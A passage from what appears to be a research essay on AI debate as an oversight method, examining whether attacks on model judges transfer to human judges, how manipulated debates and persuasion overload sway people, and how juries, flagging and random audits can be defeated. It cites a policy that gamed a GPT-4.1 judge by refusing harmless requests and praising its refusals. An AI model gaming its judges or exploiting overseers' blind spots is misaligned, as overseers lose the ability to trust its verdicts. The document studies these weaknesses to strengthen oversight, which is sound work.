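Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails when they tested reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a language model roughly followed a bell curve, and a search guided by gradients found no extreme scores. This is mildly reassuring for short searches. But a sample of 16,000 texts could easily miss a flaw that fewer than one in 5,000 would trigger, and the reward models were small and were not judging debates.

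Kwa and colleagues also doubt that shared value and private error are independent in practice. In one of their examples, errors follow a bell curve but occur only for outputs whose true value is within one standard deviation of the average. High scores then come almost entirely from these outputs, so even an unlimited search improves true value by at most one standard deviation. A model judge could behave this way if it were erratic about arguments that people find unpersuasive and reliable about those they find persuasive. If a private flaw tends to occur with text that people find strange, selection could even push human verdicts toward the truth.

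### Tricks that work only on models

An attack that works on several models may still exploit a flaw that people do not share. For example, Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale found a policy that refused harmless requests and praised its own refusals. On a creative writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, this policy ranked above Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini, which were much more capable.

A person who asks for a short story has no reason to prefer a refusal. The experiment did not include human readers, but the trick that worked on GPT-4.1 would almost certainly fail on people, even though it transferred well between models. It was also written in fluent English, so a filter for unnatural text would not have caught it.

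Using several models in the search removes quirks that belong to only one of them. Suppose each of k models has a correlation of r with people and c with every other model. Their average score has a correlation with people of

r / √((1 + (k − 1)c) / k).

With r = 0.3 and c = 0.6, using six models raises the correlation from 0.30 to 0.37, and no number of models can raise it above 0.39. The remaining errors are common to the models but not to people, so averaging cannot remove them. Adding models with different training would help more than adding similar ones, because it lowers c. Elsayed and colleagues' ten classifiers fit this reasoning. Attacks that work on many models are more likely to work on people, but researchers still have to test them on people.

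### Readable text and an opponent who replies

Meaningless strings from a gradient search fail the requirement that the text read naturally. Wen and colleagues' arguments and programs met it because training had made them more coherent. The programs also became harder to follow, which helped the attack. Students who could not understand the code relied on tests instead, and the wrong programs passed those tests. An attack can thus exploit a person's limited time and patience. A search guided by a model that traces every line of tangled code would miss such an attack.

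Neither the image studies nor the work by Wen and colleagues involved an opponent. In a debate, the other side could point out that a statistic does not appear in the story, or could supply an input on which the program fails. The shifts of 18 to 24 points are therefore closer to what we would expect from consultancy than from debate.

An opponent's rebuttal can also affect the two kinds of judge differently. A model that checks the rebuttal against the contract may reject a false claim that still persuades a councillor who doesn't check. To measure transfer in a debate, researchers should let the opponent read the attack and write a new reply, then have both kinds of judge give verdicts on the whole exchange.

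### Manipulated debates about detective stories

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, from October 2026, comes closer to such a test than any of these experiments. Its researchers created debates about four short detective stories. One language model argued that the real culprit was guilty, and another accused an innocent suspect. Each side presented favorable facts, then an argument, then a rebuttal. Readers saw the debate but not the story.

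The researchers rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to exploit one of four biases. The rewritten side organized its case around facts stated at the start (anchoring), added length and detail, or used faulty reasoning or jargon. The manipulations favored the culprit's accuser in half of the manipulated debates and the innocent suspect's accuser in the other half. There were 68 debates in total, with two versions of each manipulation and one unmanipulated debate per story.

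To screen each manipulation, six language models each judged the original debate and the manipulated one. The researchers kept a manipulation if at least one model switched to the manipulated side and none switched away from it. Otherwise, they generated a new version and tried again.

They then recruited people to judge one debate each, paying them $4.50 plus a bonus for the right answer. After exclusions, 369 people remained, of whom 297 had read a manipulated debate. The manipulations moved verdicts toward the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). The estimates for individual manipulations ranged from 7.1 points for faulty reasoning to 11.1 for added length, but none was statistically significant on its own. About 75 people read each manipulation, too few to show which ones worked.

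The 8.6 points are half the gap between the two manipulated conditions. People chose the first speaker's suspect in 66.9% of debates where the researchers had manipulated the first speaker, and in 49.7% where they had manipulated the second. Without any manipulation, the share was 70.8%. Compared with the unmanipulated debates, the second speaker gained 21 points from a manipulation and the first speaker gained nothing. The first speaker may have had less room to gain, but the 70.8% figure could easily be off by 10 points because only 72 people judged unmanipulated debates.

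Speaking order seemed to matter at least as much. People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, the researchers kept the same order in every debate about a given story. That side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the gap could instead come from the second pair of stories being harder. Among readers who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the first pair, and 51% and 29% in the second.

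When asked after giving their verdicts, only 30% of the people who read a manipulated debate correctly identified the manipulated side. Those who did had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Recognizing a manipulation may help people resist it, but someone who has just rejected a side is also probably more inclined to call it biased. Familiarity with the type of bias made no difference.

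### What the screening can and cannot predict

The models differed greatly in how often they switched. Each model could switch toward the manipulated side only in the 32 debates that favored the side it had originally rejected.

| Model | Switches toward the manipulated side, out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24 |
| GPT-5.4 | 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 |
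| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 |

The screening affected these counts, so they are not rates of vulnerability. In a story about a missing school trophy, only Gemini 2.5 Flash at first accused the innocent suspect. All eight manipulations in favor of the culprit's accuser therefore had to change this one model's verdict to pass. Across the four stories, 38 of the 64 manipulated debates passed because of a single model.

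The test was also fairly easy to pass. Suppose three models start on each side, and each has a 10% chance of changing its verdict on any rewritten debate, even if the manipulation is useless. There is a 27% chance that at least one model switches toward the manipulated side, and a 73% chance that none switches away. A useless manipulation would meet both conditions and pass about one time in five, so the researchers would need about five attempts on average to get one that passed.

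Such a screen selects only weakly. If it amounts to choosing the best of five, then with r = 0.3 and a spread of 5 points between arguments, as before, it would move people by less than 2 points. Most of the 8.6-point shift would have come from the manipulations themselves. These assumed values could be wrong, but the study's data can't correct them. Its human readers saw no unscreened manipulations, so it measured only the total shift, not the part due to selection. The study provides good evidence that the way an argument is written can move people in a debate, but no evidence that the models' verdicts predict which versions will move them most.

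The researchers had planned to compare human and model verdicts but dropped the comparison. One reason they gave was that manipulations chosen with the help of models had moved people in the same direction. But rejected manipulations might have moved people just as far. The published data can't show whether they would have, because each manipulated debate had only four or five readers. A comparison between debates that moved one model and those that moved several would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way, and the two groups contain different mixes of stories.

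The study also did not test whether a reply would undo the effect. The researchers changed only the manipulated side's turns and kept the opponent's original ones, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy, translate the jargon or object that a long speech added nothing new. In training, an opponent would be rewarded for doing so. The effect may therefore be smaller than 8.6 points in a debate where both sides adapt, or larger if the manipulated side can also learn from the opponent's replies.

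To test the screening directly, researchers could randomly assign people to two groups. One would read debates with manipulations that passed the screening, and the other would read debates with unscreened manipulations picked at random from the same generator. Detecting a difference of 5 percentage points would take about 1,570 readers in each group, assuming that about half of them choose the manipulated side. At $4.50 a reader, the two groups would cost about $14,000. A third group of the same size could read debates in which the opponent had rewritten its reply to answer the manipulation, for about $7,000 more.

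## What a failed attack on a model judge shows about people

If a search fails to fool a model judge, this shows only that the model rejected the arguments tried, not that people would have rejected them too. A successful search gives researchers an argument that they can show to people.

### What a search without a success can rule out

One argument that fools a judge is enough to prove that the judge has a flaw, provided that the judge still accepts it when researchers ask again. A failed search does not prove that nothing fools the judge, because it tried only some of the arguments that someone could write.

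A failed search does limit the success rate, though. If m independent attempts all fail, the highest rate p that would still produce this result 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m) ≈ 3/m,

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. After 10,000 failures, researchers can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.03% of such attempts would succeed.

An attacker can make many attempts too. If the true rate is 3/m, an attacker with m attempts gets at least one success with probability

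1 − (1 − 3/m)ᵐ ≈ 1 − e⁻³ ≈ 95%.

The test therefore cannot rule out that someone who repeated it would almost certainly fool the judge. This is the worst case compatible with the result, not a forecast. A researcher who thought beforehand that every success rate from 0 to 1 was equally likely would put the attacker's chance at about 50%, and one who expected a tiny rate would put it lower.

Guarding against a persistent attacker takes a much larger test. To keep an attacker with A attempts below a 1% chance of success, the success rate per attempt, p, has to be under about 0.01/A, and showing this takes about 300A attempts that all fail. For a debater that plays 100,000 debates in training, that is 30 million attempts.

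These figures assume independent attempts. If 1,000 arguments consist of 20 ideas, each worded 50 ways, the test is closer to 20 attempts, and as many as 14% of the debater's ideas might still work. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI systems with the same parameters, data and training may produce more correlated work than people do. The limit also applies only to the debater that wrote the arguments, since another debater may have different ideas.

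### How much of the model's resistance carries over

Suppose researchers think it is 50% likely that people fall for a certain kind of false argument. Their search would find this weakness 80% of the time in a judge that had it. If they could afford to run the search on people and it failed, the probability that people have the weakness would drop to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%.

Now suppose they search on a model that has the weakness in half of the cases where people have it, and never otherwise. If people have the weakness, the search now fails 60% of the time, so a failure lowers the probability that people have it only to 38%. Even a perfect search of the model would leave it at 33%. More computing time cannot lower it further, and only a more humanlike judge or a test on people can reduce the remaining uncertainty.

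Figures from the COVID-19 debates that Rahman and colleagues ran imply that when GPT-4o reached the right verdict on a claim, the human judge was still wrong about 23% of the time, compared with 30% over all claims. The model's success was therefore only weak evidence that a person would succeed too. Nobody had optimized the arguments in those debates, so the relation between model and human verdicts could be weaker or stronger under attack.

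### Questions the model can already answer

Models often know the answer before the debate starts, so fewer attacks test how they handle arguments. If a model knows the answers to 90% of the questions and always sticks to them, only 100 of 1,000 failed attacks tested this. The upper limit on the success rate for the remaining questions is then 3%, rather than the 0.3% it appeared to be.

Researchers can ask the judge model each question before the debate and set aside those it answers correctly. They can also ask the judge why it rejected an argument. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides material for checking its explanation, with long solutions to hard questions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language. Experts verified many of the correct solutions and identified the errors in flawed ones. A judge that calls a solution flawed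 but points to the wrong error may have recognized that the conclusion was wrong, or guessed. To isolate this problem, one set of programming examples includes arguments that reach the right verdict on a program but misidentify its errors.

*FindTheFlaws* also suggests using a model that does badly on one of these datasets as the judge for that dataset. This makes prior knowledge less of a problem but may introduce a new one, because a model can do badly for entirely different reasons than a layperson would.

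### Tired, hurried and already convinced

Human judges get tired, skip steps when time is short, and may favor whichever side speaks first. A model judge that starts each debate in a fresh session does not get tired over a series of debates. A debater can exploit human fatigue by making the debate longer, but a search for attacks on such a model is unlikely to find this tactic.

People also become attached to what they already believe. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Confirmation Bias* with 106 UK freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. Each question had two possible answers, and the topics were contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban translation. Participants first gave a probability for each answer. They then read an answer from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, knowing that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". After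 about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools, they gave a final probability. Half of the participants also received a list of things to check, written by GPT-4.

Participants ended up with 74% of the questions right without the list and 73% with it, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so anyone who had accepted all its answers would have done about as well. When its answer was wrong, participants believed it more after their research than before, though their belief rose less than when its answer was right.

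Their written explanations help explain this. Many participants became more confident because they had found nothing that contradicted the model. This is the same mistake as treating a failed attack as proof that a judge is robust. A short search by someone who doesn't know where to look often finds nothing. The list of things to check did not solve the problem. For the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its suggestions would lead a layperson toward the right answer.

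The experiment had no opponent, and Recchia and colleagues stress that it is weak evidence about debates with several turns. Their preliminary experiment, with 192 people and the weaker GPT-3.5, was closer to a debate. The model alone was right 75% of the time, people who could chat with it were right 69% of the time, and people who also saw arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time. According to the extended version of *Confirmation Bias* (2025), seeing arguments for both answers improved accuracy on questions the model got wrong. This is a good sign for debate, because those are the questions on which an overseer needs help.

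Recchia and colleagues cite several studies that observed confirmation bias in language models. But an attack test will reveal this bias only if the judge starts out believing something, and most tests present two sides to a model that favors neither at the start. Real overseers will usually know which answer the system gave and that the system is right most of the time. Researchers can imitate this by showing the model judge the system's answer before the debate. They will still have to find out whether the model holds on to that answer as a person would. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, models told to hold a false belief did not behave much like people who really held one.

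### Persuaders stronger than the ones in the test

A judge that resists one persuader may give in to a better one. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used four experiments with 18,978 conversations to measure how much persuaders can differ. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The comparison group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

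| Human persuaders | AI's advantage in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited laypeople | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |
| Laypeople who did best in a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters, four of them world champions, had helped choose the topics, spent about eight hours preparing, and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. Most later returned for another eight hours of practice with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI still won by 4.1 points. Its advantage disappeared only when the researchers made it wait about 90 seconds before each reply and write about as much as a person, which reduced its messages from 294 words to 55.

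Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the advantage to how much information the AI gave. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

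These results weaken the evidence from trials with human debaters. In the New York University experiments, judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, but the debaters were people, who could not produce 300 words in a second. The results also suggest that a search against a model judge could easily miss attacks that work by giving a person too much to check. A person with ten minutes to read would struggle to check thirty-seven claims, but a model can check them almost as easily as twelve. If such an attack failed on a model, that would not show that the councillor in the bus-fare debate could keep up.

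The comparison with debate has limits. The conversations were about political opinions, where there is often no right answer, and nobody argued for the other side. In a debate, the honest side could make just as many claims, and a word limit could hold both sides to a human pace. Most of the AI's effect also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up after a median of ten months. This matters little for debate, because a judge gives the verdict immediately after reading.

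People might be more careful if they know they are judging AI systems. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026) found that people who knew or suspected that an AI was involved became more critical of its arguments. However, Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

### Designing a debate around unknown errors

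If testing can't show where people go wrong, a debate could be designed to tolerate some mistakes wherever they occur. Irving (2025) proposed a way to do this in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. He assumes that a long debate eventually reduces to small questions that a person answers. Let μ be a distribution of such questions, meaning how often each one comes up. He also assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from μ, but that nobody knows which ones.

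One debater, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and her critic, Bob, tries to refute it. Irving lets Bob choose, before the debate, a set of questions that makes up at most a fraction ε of μ. Whenever the debate reaches one of these questions, Bob can replace the person's answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive any pattern of human errors up to that size.

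For example, suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule ten answers. If Alice's case depends on a chain of five answers, Bob can win by overruling one of them. If she has eleven separate pieces of evidence, each sufficient alone and each resting on a different question, Bob can't overrule them all. The rule therefore favors cases with a lot of independent support. Alice will lose some debates in which she is right, because she has too little independent evidence to allow for the errors people might have made.

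Bob's full list of questions could be too long for anyone to write down. Irving suggested replacing the list with a frozen copy of Bob, as in cross-examination. The copy decides whether to overrule each question, with no memory of its earlier decisions, and random questions from μ check whether it overrules too many. But the copy would need to have worked out a great deal in advance, and Irving did not have a solution to that.

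### The questions people meet and the questions debaters choose

The proposal depends on whether μ is the mix of questions people normally face or the mix that trained debaters steer toward. Irving warns that the two can be very different. If people are wrong about 1% of ordinary questions, trained debaters might lead almost every debate to a question in that 1%.

Under best-of-n selection, a 1% error rate can grow to at most 20% when n is 20. When n is 100, the limit reaches 100% and gives no protection, and training has no such limit. Evidence that people judge ordinary questions well is therefore not enough to justify a small ε for a trained system.

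Irving points out that researchers can always find out which questions trained debaters choose by running the debaters. They may never know the distribution of ordinary questions equally well. Model judges can supply the huge number of verdicts that training requires. Researchers could train debaters against a model judge, collect the questions on which the debates end, and give people a sample with known answers. If people answered 300 of these questions without a mistake, then by the 3/m rule their error rate on such questions would be at most 1%, with 95% confidence.

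Debaters trained this way will steer toward questions that the model gets wrong. In the safety case sketch, the model that imitates people also supplies the rewards, so these are the questions that matter. If people give the verdicts themselves, this sample of questions only approximates the ones that matter, and the debaters may never have learned to look for the questions that people judge worst.

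### Choosing a value for ε

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked in a comment on Irving's post how anyone could choose ε. Irving wanted an assumption that experiments could check, but many of the questions that matter have no true answers to compare people's answers with.

Dai also gave an example to show how much power the rule might give Bob. In it, the human judge is replaced by a source that can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop, and Alice and Bob debate one particular program. The questions relevant to this program are a tiny fraction of all questions about programs, so Bob can overrule every one of them. Alice then loses unless she can prove the answer herself, even though the source never makes a mistake. Dai was not sure how closely real debates resemble this case.

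Irving replied that researchers can sometimes get better answers by spending more, for instance on a team of experts with plenty of time, and can then see how often ordinary judges differ from the team. This requires them to know μ, which he called hard. Otherwise, he said, they can raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly. He conceded that this option "isn't amazing", and he did not address the example about programs.

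Comparison with experts would reveal mistakes caused by haste or ignorance, but not mistakes the experts share. The other option produces a number that may be unrelated to human error. If people are wrong about 3% of questions and the system becomes useless when ε reaches 2%, developers who follow this advice will set ε too low and have no sign that they have done so.

Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, wanted a more detailed theory of human error. He noted that people make more mistakes when tired, rushed, stressed or manipulated, and that manipulation can push their mistakes in a predictable direction. This is a problem for any fixed ε, because a debater could increase the fraction during the debate. The experiments on confirmation bias and persuasion are reasons to take that possibility seriously.

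### What failed attacks are good for

Failed attacks are still useful for comparing protocols. Suppose a search attacks the same model judge 1,000 times under consultancy and 1,000 times under debate, and succeeds 30 times under consultancy but never under debate. Chance cannot plausibly explain this difference, so debate protects this judge better against this search. If the search fails under both protocols, researchers can use a weaker judge or a longer search until it succeeds under at least one.

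Such a ranking can hold for people even if the success rates don't, as long as changing the protocol affects human and model judges in the same direction. But in the study by Carro and colleagues, debate made people more accurate and the small model Gemma-3-4B less accurate, so an experimenter with only that model would have drawn the wrong conclusion about people. The ranking is more credible if several dissimilar models produce it.

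The search also has to be able to find the failure in question. Irving has said that most oversight experiments since the original debate paper were too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing an error that neither side can locate. If they don't appear in short debates about easy questions, that is no evidence that they wouldn't appear in debates about hard ones. Researchers can check the strength of a search by planting flaws in a copy of the judge, for example by training it to believe any claim that cites a certain regulation, and counting how many the search finds.

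A failed attack can also show that an attack with few attempts is unlikely to succeed. After 100,000 independent failures, the success rate is at most 0.003%, so an attacker who gets only 100 similar attempts has at most a 0.3% chance of fooling the judge. Developers who use a model as the overseer can lower that maximum by limiting how many arguments anyone may submit.

The protection is less direct for human judges. An outsider who wants to mislead people has the same budget problem as the researchers, and will probably search against a model first. If a thorough search finds no attack that works on the model, the outsider must either try untested arguments on people or pay people for verdicts. A debater that trains on human verdicts, or on a model that closely imitates them, does not have this problem.

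## Panels and pipelines that mix people and models

People are too slow to read every debate, and model judges may have flaws that people lack, so developers will probably want to use both. A mixed panel is any arrangement in which both people and models contribute to the verdict. How well it protects against attacks depends on how it combines their judgments, because this determines which judges an attacker has to fool.

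### Four ways to combine verdicts

Suppose again that a debater falsely argues that the bus company may raise its fares. The council could set up its judging in four ways:

- **Joint vote.** Several people and models read the debate, and the majority decides. The attacker must fool a majority.
- **Double approval.** The council accepts the claim only if a model and the councillor both accept it. The attacker must fool both.
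- **Flagging.** A model reads every debate and sends the councillor only the suspicious ones, on which the councillor has the last word. The attacker must fool the model or, failing that, the councillor.
- **Random audits.** The model decides, and people recheck a small random sample. The attacker must fool the model and, in the sampled debates, the auditor too.

Assume that a false argument has a 20% chance of fooling any one judge. If three judges err independently, the chance that it fools at least two of them is

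3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%.

Three identical judges always vote the same way, so the chance that a false claim gets through stays at 20%. A panel of one person and two copies of the same model also has a 20% chance, because the two copies can always outvote the person. Double approval lowers the chance to 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, again if errors are independent. Flagging raises it to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 36%, because a false claim gets through if the model misses it, or if the model flags it and the councillor clears it.

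Flagging therefore stops fewer false claims than the model would alone, but it lets the councillor accept true claims that the model wrongly flagged. Double approval rejects more true claims than either judge would alone. If each judge independently accepts 80% of true claims, both accept only 64% of them.

All of these figures are for arguments that nobody tailored to fool the model. An attacker who can easily test many arguments against the model will use one that has already fooled it.

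| Arrangement | Ordinary false argument | Fools the model and 20% of people | Fools the model and 50% of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of two people and one model | 10.4% | 36% | 75% |
| Vote of one person and two copies of the model | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Model and person must both accept | 4% | 20% | 50% |
| Person sees only what the model flags | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| Model decides, people audit 1% | 19.8% | 99.2% | 99.5% |

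In the first row, the attacker already has the model's vote and needs to win over only one of the two people. The panel therefore fails 36% of the time, compared with 20% for one person judging alone.

Under double approval, the attacker's success rate is how often people fall for the arguments that fool the model. It is 20% only if the model's mistakes are unrelated to people's. In the COVID-19 debates that Rahman and colleagues ran, the figures imply that people were wrong about 46% of the claims that GPT-4o also got wrong, compared with 30% of all claims. A search for attacks might raise the rate if it finds flaws that people share with the model, or lower it if it finds flaws that only the model has.

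When a model flags suspicious debates for a person to review, an attack that fools the model never reaches the reviewer. Even perfect accuracy on the flagged debates would therefore provide no evidence about the attacks the model misses.

### What random audits can catch

Auditing 1% of debates hardly changes the outcome of any one attack. The purpose is to discover that attacks are happening. If people audit a share a of debates and spot a share d of the attacks they read, the chance of catching at least one of m attacks is

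1 − (1 − ad)ᵐ.

With 1,000 attacked debates and 1% of debates audited, the chance of catching at least one attack is 99% if auditors spot half of the attacks they read, but only 39% if they spot 5%. The value of auditing thus depends on how often attacks that fool the model also fool people. An auditor will probably notice an argument that exploits a flaw only the model has, such as a refusal that contains praise for itself, but is likely to be persuaded by one that exploits a flaw people share.

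In the detective-story debates, 30% of readers correctly named the manipulated side and only 11% identified the type of manipulation, according to *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. These rates are a rough guide to what people notice. If auditors spotted attacks at the same rates, the chance of at least one catch would be 95% or 67%, respectively. The 95% figure is probably too optimistic, because readers had only two sides to choose from and some must have guessed. But those readers could not see the story, while an auditor could have the whole contract and a day to read it.

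Auditors might also do better if they knew what to look for. Among the 242 people who explained their verdicts, those who concentrated on physical evidence named the right culprit 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Better reasoners may look for physical evidence anyway, so this difference does not show that directing people to it would help. The paper suggests testing checklists like those proposed for courtroom judges, but the checklist that Recchia and colleagues tested made no difference.

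More audits can make up for poor auditors, but many more are needed. If auditors check a fraction a of debates and spot a fraction d of the attacks in them, they catch the first attack after 1/(ad) attacked debates on average. With 1% of debates audited, that is 200 debates if auditors spot half of the attacks and 2,000 if they spot 5%. The weaker auditors would have to check ten times as many debates to catch attacks as early. Audits are also a weak deterrent in training. If a trick turns a certain loss into a win worth one point, the penalty for being caught would have to be about 200 points in the first case and 2,000 in the second to cancel the expected gain.

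### Why a jury can make things worse

The argument for juries goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, whose 1785 theorem was the first of the results collected in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*. If voters choose between two answers, each is right more than half the time, and their errors are independent, then the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows. If each voter is wrong more than half the time, that chance falls toward zero.

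A debater can choose whether the jury faces an argument that fools most people. Suppose one trick fools 80% of people, and no other false argument fools anyone. If the trick appears in a quarter of debates, a single judge is wrong in 20% of all debates. A majority of three is wrong in 89.6% of the debates with the trick, or 22.4% of all debates. The jury does slightly worse than one judge, even though each juror is right 80% of the time overall. If a trained debater uses the trick in every debate, the jury is wrong in nearly 90% of them.

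Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at UK AISI, describes the same danger in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* (2026) and proposes "debate-by-jury" as a partial remedy. Juries help if the jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, but combining votes can amplify a bias the jurors share. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* also lists finding the right number and type of judges as one way to improve human input.

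Diversity on a panel helps when its members make different mistakes. If a trick that fools 80% of laypeople fools only 10% of contract lawyers, a jury of two lawyers and one layperson falls for it about 15% of the time. The attacker then has to find a trick that also works on lawyers, which may be harder.

In a longer analysis, also from 2026, Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata raised four open questions about such juries. Carro and colleagues ran experiments on all four, which they summarize as whether votes should depend on confidence, how diverse the jurors should be, whether jurors should talk to each other, and whether people and models should serve on the same jury.

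### Three people are a little better than one

To test majority voting, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had each read the same debate in one of three experiments into 72 groups of three afterward. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. When votes were weighted by each person's stated confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both increases were statistically significant.

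Most of the improvement came from reading the debate, which also helped people individually. Across the three experiments, the share of the 324 people who were right rose from 48% to 59%. If three people are each right 58.6% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 62.8% of the time, close to the observed 62.5%. This fits the theory of juries, but with only 72 groups the margin of error is about 11 points either way, so the data are also compatible with no benefit from voting.

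The jurors' initial beliefs still mattered a great deal. Groups in which most people began with a true general belief about the topic ended up right 83.3% of the time. Groups in which most people began with a false one were right 41.7% of the time after debate and voting, up from 19.4%.

Confidence weighting had the highest accuracy, but it beat simple voting by only two groups out of 72. It could also give an attacker a new weakness to exploit. In the same study, the average confidence of people who heard a single consultant rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, but their accuracy did not improve. An argument with this effect would give the people it fooled more weight in the vote.

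Discussion did not improve accuracy in another experiment, in which 127 people talked in small groups for three to ten minutes after reading a debate. A coordinator encouraged everyone to take part. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Carro and colleagues instructed the models to hold true or false general beliefs, as in some of their single-judge tests. The true belief had a majority of one in half of the panels, and the false belief did in the other half, so accuracy started near 50% in panels made of copies of one model. The table includes the human results for comparison. Results are counted by group for the votes and by individual judge for the discussions.

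| Panel | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| People in small groups | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | |
| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Seven judges drawn from five models | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

No panel of models gained significantly from debate, and panels of seven were not reliably better than panels of three. The diverse panel's accuracy fell slightly after the debate, then rose significantly during its discussion, by 6 points, half of which made up for the earlier loss. Copies of Claude Sonnet 4 became slightly less accurate when they discussed the question, and requiring them to reach a consensus significantly lowered the accuracy of three-judge panels, from 49.0% to 44.0%.

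Copies of the same model tended to follow the majority. In panels of three, judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach consensus, minority judges gave in 53.8% of the time. Minority judges with the right answer abandoned it somewhat more often than those with the wrong answer corrected it. In diverse panels of seven, this pattern was reversed, with 11.1% abandoning a right answer and 27.8% correcting a wrong one. An attacker who fools most of a uniform panel can therefore expect some of the remaining judges to switch during discussion.

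This is encouraging for diverse panels, but Carro and colleagues call their jury results preliminary. Their diverse judges also had different personas, so the benefit may not have come from using different models. They also did not test voting with diverse panels, so it is unknown whether the discussion was necessary.

Different models may still make the same mistakes. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 16 small models, with up to 14 billion parameters, a reference answer and asked them to judge whether answers to reasoning questions were right. They then formed all ten possible juries of three from the best five models. The juries' accuracy ranged from 88.82% to 89.61%, and the best jury beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points.

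Three judges that each err independently on 11% of cases would reach a wrong majority verdict on only 3.4%. The best jury was wrong on 10.4%, so voting removed almost none of the errors. The five judges came from two model families, Phi-4 and Qwen 3, which may partly explain why their errors overlapped. Some of the shared errors may also be mistakes in the answer key. When Laddha and colleagues let panels critique and revise their verdicts over several rounds, accuracy fell in every configuration they tried.

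Voting does not always remove a tendency that the models share, even when the instructions warn against it. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gave a panel of three models 150 claims with mixed evidence. The models could answer that the evidence conflicted, and their instructions described this option in detail, but the panel still took a side on 28 claims (18.7%). It did so with an average confidence of 0.96 on the claim that face masks cause hypoxia (a lack of oxygen). The evidence contradicted this claim for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time.

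Xu points out that majority voting reinforces a bias the judges share. The exact rate is uncertain because the labels come from an existing dataset and nobody has independently confirmed them. More hopefully, when two newer models were asked in a fresh session whether the evidence had two sides, they recognized the conflict in about two thirds of the cases where they had earlier taken a side. This suggests that asking one judge a second question may sometimes reveal more than putting the same question to three judges.

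Unanimous agreement among models is therefore weak reassurance. Dewan similarly argues in *When Consensus Acquits* that if someone can force a human court to agree, unanimity becomes a sign of capture, and the best defense is a rule against convicting on a unanimous vote. A developer could hardly reject every unanimous verdict, since judges also agree when the answer is obvious. But if a varied panel that normally splits on hard questions suddenly starts agreeing on them, someone should read the debates.

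### A person in discussion with two models

In the only experiment that put people and models on a panel together, each of 105 people read a debate and then joined a chat with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Carro and colleagues did not tell them who the other participants were. Each model had a persona and an assigned statement to defend, and contributions were limited to 50 words over three turns. People's accuracy was 50.5% at the start, 54.3% after the debate and 57.1% after the chat, but neither increase was significant. During the chat, nine people switched to the right answer and six switched away from it.

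There was little reason to expect more from this design, because the two models defended opposite statements regardless of what they would have concluded themselves. The chat therefore resembled a second, shorter debate, and the models had no vote. We can infer little from the result about panels in which models give their own verdicts and people can learn from them. Carro and colleagues cite more favorable earlier work by Abels and Lenaerts (2025) on crowds of 2 to 16 members. Crowds that combined people and models did better than crowds of either alone, because the models were individually more accurate and the people differed more from one another.

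None of these panels faced an optimized attack, so their results, too, are evidence only about average-case robustness, as Carro and colleagues acknowledge. A debater trained on a panel's verdicts would be rewarded whenever it won a majority, so it would learn whatever persuades most of the jurors at once.

### Accepting a claim only after it passes checks

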